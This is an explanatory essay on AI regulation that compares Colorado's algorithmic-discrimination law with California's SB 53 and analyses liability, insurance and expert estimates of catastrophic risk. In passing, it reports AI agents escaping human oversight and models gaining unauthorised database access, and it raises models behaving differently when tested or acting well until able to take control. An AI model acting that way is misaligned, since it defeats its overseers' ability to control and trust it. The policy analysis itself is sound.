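# Regulating to lower the probability of AI catastrophe alongside present AI harms

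## Present harms, catastrophic risks and the laws aimed at each

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have two aims, which they usually pursue in separate laws. One is to address the harm AI systems already do, such as when a lender's software turns down a qualified borrower or a scammer clones a relative's voice to ask for money. The other is to make a very large disaster less likely, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help. Supporters of laws against catastrophe argue that rules and lawsuits designed for everyday harms will not prevent one, so separate laws are needed. Critics think such laws are premature, too vague to enforce, or a distraction from the people AI already harms.

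### Four definitions

Present harm is damage that AI systems already cause and that people can observe and count, such as discrimination, fraud or loss of privacy. In the usual example, an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and the software picks up a bias from past hiring decisions and ranks people with certain names below equally qualified rivals. James Coleman, the president of Colorado's Senate, described experiencing this bias from a human employer in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). He applied for a job and heard nothing, then applied again two weeks later as James instead of Rashad and got it. He argued that software should not be allowed to do the same. An investigator can test for this harm by sending matched applications and counting the rejections.

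Catastrophic risk is the chance of a very large AI-caused disaster, though definitions differ on how large. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage above $1 billion, from a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a model giving expert-level help to someone who makes or releases a biological weapon.

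Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. An engineered disease that killed everyone would be the clearest example. If an attack using the same technique killed 200 people, it would be a catastrophe under California's definition but far from existential. People often switch between catastrophic and existential risk in public debate, which makes it hard to tell what they disagree about.

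A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the strongest model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them, and California's threshold is 10^26 operations. A bank's credit-scoring program is not a frontier model, even if it wrongly refuses credit to many people.

### Colorado's law on discrimination

Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed the Colorado AI Act on 17 May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers of these systems and companies using them had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, which means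 unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people on grounds such as race or sex when an AI system is in use. A company using such a system was legally presumed to have taken reasonable care if it ran a risk management programme, completed an impact assessment (a written study of what the system might do to people), reviewed the system every year and offered a human appeal where feasible, among other steps.

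Nobody ever had to comply with the Colorado act. Legislators moved its start date from February to June 2026. In December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order that criticised the act by name and sought preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado on free speech and equal protection grounds, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case.

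On 14 May 2026 Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 provisions. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, lists the requirements the state dropped: the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first one "was pretty aggressive".

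The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires companies from 1 January 2027 to tell people before software materially influences a decision about them in employment, lending, housing, insurance, education, health care or essential public services. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation, according to the summary in Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). People can still sue under older laws against discrimination.

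*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that even the narrower act covers nonprofits and has no exemption for small companies. The detailed rules were still in draft in late October 2026. EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, and complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs.

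### California's law on catastrophe

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, he convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. Analysts for the California State Assembly described the new bill as "very light-touch".

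The main duties fall on the largest developers of frontier models. Each must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a written plan for finding, measuring and limiting the catastrophic risks of its models. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who raise alarms. Models do not need state approval before release.

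*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, sets out the reasoning behind such a modest law. AI changes so fast that legislators may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. A law that mainly produces information is meant to ease that dilemma by giving the next legislature evidence to work from. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

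Colorado regulates decisions, so even a fairly simple scoring program is covered if it helps determine who gets a loan. California regulates models based on what they might be able to do, before anyone has used them to cause harm. Governor Newsom's own objection to SB 1047 was based on this difference. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he thought the bill imposed strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether it was being used in a high-risk setting.

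The two laws also rely on different people to notice problems. In Colorado, a rejected applicant has a reason to complain. SB 53 addresses disasters that have not happened yet, so it cannot rely on victims to come forward and instead depends on developers' disclosures, employees and state officials. The same product can fall under both kinds of law. If a Colorado employer used a frontier model to rank job applicants, the employer would have to notify them under Colorado's act, and the model's developer would still have its duties under California's law.

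Laws on present harm, like laws on catastrophe, can require prevention. Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to assess their systems and manage the risks whether or not anyone had yet suffered discrimination, though the legislature removed most of these requirements in 2026. An argument for separate legislation on catastrophe therefore has to show that catastrophe calls for a different kind of prevention, not just that prevention is valuable.

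### Whether the probability is low

Policy writers often describe AI catastrophe as a "low-probability, high-impact" event, but the low probability is an estimate, and some experts reject it.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the chance of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like reducing the dangers of nuclear war and pandemics. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability of extinction, so someone who put the chance at one in a thousand and someone who put it at one in three could both sign it.

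Others have since used stronger language. In a letter to the US Senate on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and many other organisations wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They cited a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped human oversight. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers likewise regard some previously hypothetical dangers as documented, because models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents are evidence that the dangerous abilities exist, but they do not show how likely a disaster on California's scale is, let alone extinction.

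Some of the disagreement arises because people have different events in mind. Human extinction through AI would also kill more than 50 people, so an AI disaster that kills more than 50 people is at least as likely as extinction, and probably much more likely. A person can consistently expect an AI system to carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack within a few years and still think extinction is remote. SB 53 contains no numerical probability and refers only to a "foreseeable and material risk". Calling the whole subject low-probability therefore means taking a position on how likely the smaller disasters are, which is itself disputed.

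### Four positions

The people and organisations in this debate fall roughly into four camps, though few of them fit neatly.

EPIC fairly represents those who put present harms first. For years it has advocated "centering privacy and other civil rights in AI policy", and in Colorado it fought to keep duties that protect job applicants and tenants. Someone can emphasize present harms without opposing every law on catastrophe.

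The Center for AI Safety puts catastrophic risk first because it considers extinction a risk in the same class as nuclear war. The letter from ARI and its allies has similar priorities. Its signatories ask Congress for, at minimum, binding government standards and mandatory independent audits of advanced AI, and they mention child safety on chatbots as one of several further measures that deserve attention.

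A third group wants to address both present harms and catastrophic risks, as separate goals with separate laws. Newsom signed SB 53 and, a year later, new protections for workers (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). Consumer Reports also belongs to this group, since it backed Colorado's 2024 act and signed the letter to the Senate.

Others want neither kind of law yet. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed two California laws on AI audits in September 2026, partly on the grounds that national and international standards were still developing, Xinhua reports. Although Polis signed both of Colorado's laws, he supported a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to EPIC. Both objected to state rules in particular, so they could still support a federal law later.

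### Chronology

- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction.
- 17 May 2024: Colorado enacts its AI Act, on discrimination.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on catastrophic risk.
- June 2025: Newsom's expert group publishes its report on frontier AI policy.
- 28 August 2025: Colorado postpones its act to 30 June 2026.
- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
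- December 2025: Trump issues the executive order against state AI laws.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- May 2026: European Union bodies agree to delay parts of the EU's AI Act, an event that Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) places among the pressures behind Colorado's retreat.
- 14 May 2026: Colorado repeals and replaces its AI Act.
- 23 July 2026: Members of both parties propose the FRONTIER Act, a set of national rules for advanced AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
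- 9 September 2026: California enacts its two laws on AI audits.
- October 2026: The White House unveils a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, as Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report.
- 4 December 2026: Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious proposals before Congress (a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act), all of which would let the federal government block dangerous models.

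## Why existing rules and lawsuits may not prevent a catastrophe

Much of safety law develops in response to accidents. Suppose a new space heater has a faulty thermostat and sets fire to a house. The family sues, an investigator traces the fire to the thermostat, and the manufacturer pays for the house and redesigns the heater. Other manufacturers see what the fault cost and check their own thermostats. Insurers charge more to companies that don't, and if the fires continue, a regulator writes a standard. The fault is corrected after a few houses burn, even though nobody foresaw it.

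Present harms from AI roughly fit this pattern. A rejected job applicant can complain, an investigator can test the software, and the employer can usually afford the damages. The process often works badly because applicants may not know that software rejected them. A notice requirement like Colorado's helps with this problem.

Rules and lawsuits that rely on learning from past harm would not fit a disaster on the scale of a pandemic. If nothing like it has happened before, there are no victims to sue, insurers have no past losses to base premiums on, and regulators have little evidence to justify an expensive rule. If the damage is irreversible, the lesson comes too late. People learned about thermostats by losing one house at a time, but the first disaster from an engineered disease could kill millions, and extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. If the damage exceeds everything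 the company owns, no court can make the company pay for all of it, so the company has less reason to be careful beforehand.

Lawsuits and new legislation are better suited to smaller catastrophes. An AI-run cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage could count as catastrophic under California's SB 53, yet the victims could sue, a large developer could pay, and legislators could respond before the next attack. A large disaster may also come after warning signs. In the incidents of summer 2026, AI agents escaped human oversight without causing a catastrophe, which gave officials something to learn from. How well lawsuits and legislation would cope therefore depends a good deal on whether small accidents come before big ones.

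### Why companies and governments neglect rare disasters

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that market forces will not deal with AI's largest risks and that most proposed laws overlook them. The title borrows the risk writer Nassim Taleb's term for an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact, and looks predictable only afterwards. Kolt thinks AI is likely to produce such events because its abilities often appear without warning. In one experiment, a model that had failed completely at logic and maths problems reached near-perfect accuracy after researchers trained it for longer. Dangerous abilities could appear in the same way, and testers find only the abilities they look for.

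Kolt argues that companies have weak incentives to guard against catastrophe. A developer that holds back a model for more testing may fall behind a rival that doesn't, and when Kolt wrote, only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety. When things go wrong, much of the loss also falls on people other than the developer. In Kolt's example, a tool writes code with security flaws, and the people who suffer most are the users of the finished software, who may never have heard of the tool. They would struggle to hold its developer responsible, because the programmer who failed to check the code may also be at fault. Each user may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit, and the combined losses may be more than any company or insurer could pay.

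Most of that applies equally to ordinary harms. If a flaw costs a million people $50 each, the remedy is consumer protection or a class action, and no law on catastrophe is needed. Only the last point, about losses too large for anyone to pay, is specific to disasters. The black swan label is also awkward. SB 53 lists the kinds of disaster it covers, and a disaster that legislators can list in advance is not strictly a black swan. If they can't list it, they will have trouble deciding what companies should do about it. Kolt recommends that regulators experiment. They could, for instance, pay bounties to people who find dangerous flaws in AI systems, then secretly plant some flaws to see whether those people find them.

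*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) collects several explanations for why governments neglect catastrophic risks, which it defines as threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. Psychologists find that people tend to ignore small probabilities and events they have never experienced. Economists point out that everyone benefits from preventing a pandemic, no matter who pays for it, so each party would rather let others pay. Political scientists add that voters rarely reward a politician for spending money now to avert a disaster in fifty years.

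Agencies are also unlikely to take on an unprecedented danger unless legislators tell them to, which is a fairly good argument for a statute. According to Phillips-Robins, about a third of US federal regulations carry out explicit instructions from Congress, and most of the rest are routine updates of older rules. The Supreme Court has allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances. Kolt also cites the legal scholar Michael Livermore, who observes that catastrophic risks often cut across agencies without clearly belonging to any of them. A banking regulator can act against a biased credit model, but a general-purpose model that could help someone make a pathogen is not obviously within its authority.

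Officials also ignore plenty of risks that deserve to be ignored, so their neglect of this one is not evidence that the danger is large. The neglect has also eased. Since Kolt wrote, California has passed SB 53, and Congress now has three serious proposals on frontier models before it. Much of that activity came during or after a summer of alarming incidents, as we would expect if the psychological explanation is right.

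### When lawsuits work better than regulation

A legislature has to decide whether a new safety rule would work better than the threat of a lawsuit. Liability, a legal duty to pay for damage one has caused, can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because people who expect to pay for accidents try to avoid them. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine which approach is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

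The strongest argument for AI liability is that a developer knows more about its own model than officials do, and liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer. A regulator who prescribes precautions may choose wrong or outdated ones. But developers don't fully understand their models either, and governments sometimes know things companies don't, such as which groups are trying to build biological weapons. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) allows for the case where a company underestimates a danger and so takes too little care, even if it would have to pay for all the harm. A better-informed regulator can correct this mistake.

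Liability is also usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator must check everyone all the time. That advantage is small for frontier AI, because a regulator would have only a handful of developers to check.

Regulation has an advantage over lawsuits when the possible harm is very large or hard to trace, because those responsible may be unable to pay for the damage or may never be sued. Shavell thought the law already roughly followed this logic, leaving typical accidents mainly to the courts while regulators directly controlled serious hazards to health and the environment. If so, a law on AI catastrophe would be less novel than it seems, since it would treat frontier models as serious hazards, like chemical plants.

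### The judgment-proof problem

A person or company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the possible accident as if it would do $30,000 of harm, because that is the most he can lose. Shavell concludes that such people take up risky activities too readily and take too little care while doing them. An electric company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, then spend too little on making it safe.

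Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *h* the harm an accident would cause, and *y* the company's assets. Society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x + p(x)h*, is as small as possible. The company instead minimises *x + p(x)* × *min(y, h)*, where *min(y, h)* is the smaller of its assets and the harm. If *y* is less than *h*, the company will spend too little on care.

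Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the benefit to society exceeds the cost. But a firm worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected damages fall only from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion. It would be spending $2 billion to save $0.25 billion, so it declines, even if its executives fully understand the risk.

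That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the more common rule of negligence, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. Shavell shows that this makes the problem less severe, because proper care removes the company's whole expected liability instead of part of it. If a court would accept the precaution as reasonable care, taking it saves the company $0.5 billion, which is still far too little to justify the expense. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company were worth at least $400 billion under strict liability, or $200 billion under negligence.

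Fear of bankruptcy may make executives more cautious than this calculation implies. A reader commenting on a proposal for AI liability argued that the prospect of ruin would deter Facebook even if the damage exceeded its assets, and Shavell's model allows for companies that dislike risk. But under strict liability, executives of the $50 billion firm would pay for the precaution only if they valued it at eight times what it saves in expected damages. They might do that for a company they had founded, but executives of a start-up already risking failure probably wouldn't.

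Some developers are now much larger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A firm of that size could, on paper, pay for the full $1 trillion in damage. The precaution would save it $5 billion in expected damages, as much as society would gain, so it would spend the $2 billion.

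For that to work, victims must be able to prove what caused the disaster. Shavell's 1983 model includes the chance that a company that causes harm is never sued, and the chance that the victims lose has the same effect. If they had only a 30% chance of winning, the precaution would save the firm $1.5 billion, and the firm would again decline to take it. Victims of an engineered disease might well face such odds. They would have to show that the attacker used the firm's model and could not easily have got the same help from a textbook or a rival's model, and the evidence might be on a laptop that nobody ever finds.

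Victims can also collect only from what the firm is still worth after the disaster. A company's stock market value consists largely of expected future profits, and investors would expect much less from a company whose model had just caused a trillion-dollar disaster. If the shares lost 90% of their value, about $175 billion would remain for the victims. Shareholders would still have had a strong reason to prevent the disaster, since they would have lost nearly everything, but most of that loss would have come from the fall in the share price. The threat of lawsuits would have added only about $0.9 billion to the value of the precaution.

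Courts must also keep functioning through years of litigation. That is plausible after a $1 trillion cyberattack, less plausible after a pandemic that killed a tenth of the population, and impossible after extinction.

Finally, the firm's executives have to believe the risk estimates. If they thought the precaution would cut the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%, they would expect it to save only $0.5 billion, and would turn it down even if the courts were perfect and the firm had unlimited assets.

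Even a large firm has too little financial incentive to prevent harms that exceed its own value. For a $20 trillion disaster, halving a 1% risk would be worth $100 billion to society but at most $8.75 billion to a firm worth $1.75 trillion, so the firm would refuse to spend $10 billion on the precaution. By contrast, the $50 billion firm could pay fifty times over for a $1 billion loss, California's threshold for property damage. The judgment-proof problem is therefore a strong argument for preventive law against the largest disasters but a weak one near California's threshold, at least for big developers.

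### Making companies pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks legislators and judges can repair liability, but *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (Weil, 2024) identifies two defects in US tort law, the law on claims for injury and damage. First, victims must normally prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. To do so, they must name a precaution that would have prevented the harm, and deciding not to build or release the model doesn't count. Second, most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters after which nobody could collect adequate damages.

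Weil proposes fixing the first defect with strict liability, which would spare victims from having to prove carelessness. American courts already apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger injures a neighbour, the owner pays, however good the cage was. Courts could treat the training and release of unpredictable AI systems in the same way, or legislators could require them to. The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress, for example, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But even under strict liability, a firm worth $50 billion could lose no more than $50 billion.

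Weil's answer is to charge companies for disasters in advance. When a model causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, and the same failing could have led to a disaster, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. The extra sum would reflect the expected cost of the disaster that did not happen.

In the earlier example, the expected cost of the disaster was 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a near miss. A court could make the firm, worth $50 billion, bear that whole expected cost by awarding $50 billion in damages after a near miss. If the precaution halved the chances of both the near miss and the disaster, it would save the firm $5 billion in expected damages, so the firm would now pay for the precaution.

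The award in that example already takes everything the firm has. If the chance of a near miss were only 2%, the court would have to award $500 billion, and the firm would be judgment-proof again. Weil conceded in a reply to a reader that his framework would not work very well where executives expected few "warning shots", the small incidents that come before large ones. An AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take control might produce none.

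Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the disaster. A developer could train a model to avoid the small failures that lead to lawsuits while leaving the underlying fault in place, and everyone would then have less warning than before. Weil wants courts to scale punitive damages by how closely the risk of the small harm is correlated with the risk of disaster, so that a company pays most for the small harms whose prevention would also prevent large ones. That is sensible in principle, but someone would have to measure both the correlation and the probability of a disaster that never occurred.

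Existing US law is a further obstacle to Weil's remedy. Courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, not ordinary carelessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for calculating them from harm that didn't happen. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. Anyone who supports his remedy therefore accepts that existing law is not enough, and the remaining dispute is about what a new law should do.

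Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung regard tort law as a "gap-filler" until meaningful regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. His argument is stronger for harms a company can pay for, because no official has to know in advance which precaution is right. For larger harms, his case depends on near misses being frequent, and nobody knows how frequent they will be.

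### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Legislators could instead make developers insure themselves for more than they own. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) shows how this helps. A person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm faces an expected loss of only $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of about $5,000, so he will think harder about whether the activity is worth it. If the insurer can see how careful he is and charges him less for being careful, he also has a reason to take more care.

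Insurance can make things worse if the insurer can't see how careful the policyholder is. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric company worth $200 million has to buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. Once insured, it may skimp on inspections and staff training that don't affect its premium. Without insurance, it would have had its own $200 million at risk. AI insurers could easily face the same problem, because it is much harder to judge whether a developer's tests would reveal a dangerous ability in a model that may behave differently when tested than to check whether a building has sprinklers.

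The amount of insurance needed is also a problem. For the precaution in the earlier example to pay for itself, the $50 billion firm would need roughly $350 billion of insurance on top of its own assets. At a 1% risk, the premium would be about $3.5 billion, which the firm could afford, but probably no one would sell the policy. Weil himself says that no plausible policy could cover the largest disasters, so he also wants punitive damages. Compulsory insurance could make liability work for much larger losses than it does now, but not for the worst ones.

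Weil also wants to require insurance because it would bring in a more cautious decision-maker. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) outlines his plan, in which the amount of required insurance would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer could train or release the model only after persuading an insurer to sell it a policy it could afford. This is close to licensing, in which a developer needs government approval first, except that the insurer would make the decision instead of the government.

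A cruder alternative is to let only companies with a minimum level of assets take the risk. Shavell objects that this would shut out firms that could easily pay for the harm they are likely to do, but not for the worst they could do. For frontier AI, a $400 billion minimum would also exclude all but a few very large companies.

The United States requires insurance for nuclear power, another technology with a small chance of an enormous accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would not cover the full risk. Today the operator of each large plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every US reactor operator contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond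 that, and Congress decides what to do for the remaining victims. After a serious accident, operators give up several legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

The act shows that an industry can pool money for victims before a disaster, and that insurers will cover part of a risk they would never cover in full. Pooling also gives operators a reason to watch one another, since each would pay for the others' accidents. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up a body to inspect its members' plants. But there are far fewer frontier AI developers than nuclear operators, and they keep their methods secret from one another.

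The act is a much less encouraging precedent for making companies careful. Its main purpose was to get reactors built, and it did so partly by limiting their owners' liability. If Congress capped AI liability at $16 billion, the precaution in the example would save even the $1.75 trillion firm no more than $80 million in expected damages, instead of $5 billion. The fund would cover less than 2% of the $1 trillion loss. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses and inspects every commercial reactor, so the precedent is for combining insurance with regulation, not for leaving safety to insurers.

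Shavell's 1983 model supports combining rules with liability. Rules set a minimum that applies even to companies with little to lose, while liability pushes some of the riskier ones to do more than the rules require. The rules can therefore be less strict than they would have to be without liability. Shavell notes elsewhere that under rules alone, a company that obeys them pays nothing for the risk that remains and may take on too much of it. But if a company's assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, liability adds no incentive, and reducing the risk depends entirely on regulation. This is true of every developer, however rich, when the harm is extinction.

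The regulator in Shavell's model cannot tell how dangerous each company is, but it knows the average danger and sets the safety standard based on that average. Officials who write rules for frontier models don't know the average for the companies they regulate.

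## Whether the probability is known well enough to legislate on

A court setting punitive damages for a near miss, an insurer pricing a policy and a regulator writing a safety standard would each need some idea of how likely a disaster is, but they have no record of past disasters. Many people quote percentages anyway, and how reliable those percentages are depends on where they come from.

### What the number could mean

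The most familiar probabilities are frequencies. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from how often similar drivers, known as a reference class, have crashed. No AI system has killed a million people, so nobody can calculate a frequency for that, and smaller accidents are a poor substitute. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to reveal a trend. Any trend would also describe current systems, while people are worried about future ones.

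A probability can also come from a model of how the event would happen. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) give the example of asteroids in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger, rarer ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. An AI disaster depends on what engineers invent, what attackers want and how governments respond, and no comparable theory covers those.

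Otherwise, a probability is somebody's degree of belief. If you think an event has a 10% chance, you should be equally happy to bet on it or on drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Degrees of belief can be reliable. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about ten of them, we have reason to trust the next forecast. Nearly all published probabilities of AI catastrophe are degrees of belief, and nobody can check them this way.

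### What 272 experts believed

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected such beliefs from 272 experts in 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously answer the same questions in several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons in between. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them.

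The researchers emailed people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks, and posted a public form where anyone could volunteer. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. Of the 826 people invited by email or by a colleague, 163 completed the survey, so a large minority of the panel seems to have come through the professional networks and the public form.

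The survey divided AI risk into 24 kinds, including discrimination, fraud, weapons and unemployment. Experts rated only the kinds they said they knew about, so each kind had between 34 and 163 raters. For each kind, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

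On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. They then answered again on the assumption that everyone made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The averages for four of the five most severe risks were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
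| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers are alarming, especially as the threshold is much higher than SB 53's 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. But an expert could have given a risk a 20% probability without expecting anyone to die, because $100 billion in losses was enough to meet the threshold. Saeri and colleagues raised this figure from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. If respondents added up losses over the five years, a type of fraud that cost $20 billion a year would have reached $100 billion without any single disaster, whereas SB 53 covers only single incidents. Laws on frontier models mostly don't address two of the five risks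 that stayed above 10%: environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. If nine experts in ten say 2% and the tenth says 90%, the mean is nearly 11%, though none of them gave a figure close to that. The experts did disagree most sharply about how likely catastrophe is.

The chances of the separate risks can't simply be added together, because the risks overlap. A biological weapon made with AI help could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and one cause could set off several disasters. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, it would be about 21.5%, the figure for the largest risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined chance and warn readers not to infer that it is high.

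The experts' estimates may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't, and each expert rated their own specialty. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those are for a disaster that kills 800 million people, so they are hard to compare with the experts' estimates.

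The drop between the two columns matters more to a legislator than either column. It suggests that experts think "pragmatic" efforts would prevent almost half the risk from dangerous capabilities. But the researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a treaty. The survey is evidence that informed people take catastrophe seriously and think it partly preventable, but a legislature can't use it to estimate how much risk a particular bill would remove.

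### The case against using these estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies to much of the Delphi study, although they were writing about extinction and before the study existed. They start from the liberal principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the release of AI models because of a 10% risk should therefore be able to explain that figure. They think it can't, because there is no reference class or reliable theory for estimating the probability of extinction, only personal judgment.

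Those judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about existential risks, but hardly anyone changed their mind. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found speculation of the kind anyone might offer, such as an AI system cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

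Narayanan and Kapoor argue against settling disagreements among forecasters by trusting those with the best records, because records give almost no evidence of skill with very rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who is just as good except that she never gives any event less than a 1% chance. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would score better.

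That example exaggerates the difficulty. The two forecasters agree on 99% of events, so their scores differ mostly by luck. A test designed to catch the fault would include only rare events. Someone who gave a 1% chance to each of a thousand unrelated one-in-a-million events would expect about ten to happen and would almost certainly see none. It is much harder to answer the objection that a forecaster who passed that test on earthquakes and bank failures might still have no special insight into AI.

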